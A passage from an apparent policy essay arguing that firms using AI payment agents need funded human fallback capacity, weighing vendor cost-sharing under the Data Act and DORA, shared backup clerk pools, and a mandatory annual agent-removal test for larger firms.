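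Vendors could bear some of the cost. The Data Act already makes suppliers, rather than departing customers, bear the supplier's switching costs, though suppliers will probably recover them through their general prices. DORA requires contracts to oblige technology suppliers to help during an incident, either at no extra cost or at a price agreed beforehand. Vendors may accept duties like these, which let customers move between agents, but they have no commercial reason to pay for clerks who can do the work without agents.

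Firms could also share backup staff. Suppose 100 manufacturers each have a 5% chance a year of losing their agent for three months, and each would need three extra clerks during the outage. If the failures were independent, a pool of 15 clerks would almost always be enough. If a ban took away every firm's agent at once, they would need 300. Shared pools are therefore a cheap way to cover isolated failures, which a sector can already absorb, but they offer little protection against failures that affect every firm at once.

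A legal requirement is therefore the most reliable way to get firms to pay for working without agents. DORA is a precedent. It makes financial firms plan their exits at their own expense and adjusts the testing to their size and risk. A similar rule for payments agents could require an annual removal test without any agent, but only for firms whose agents release more than a certain amount each month. A small business with 50 invoices could pay them by hand in little more than a day, so it would gain almost nothing from a formal test.
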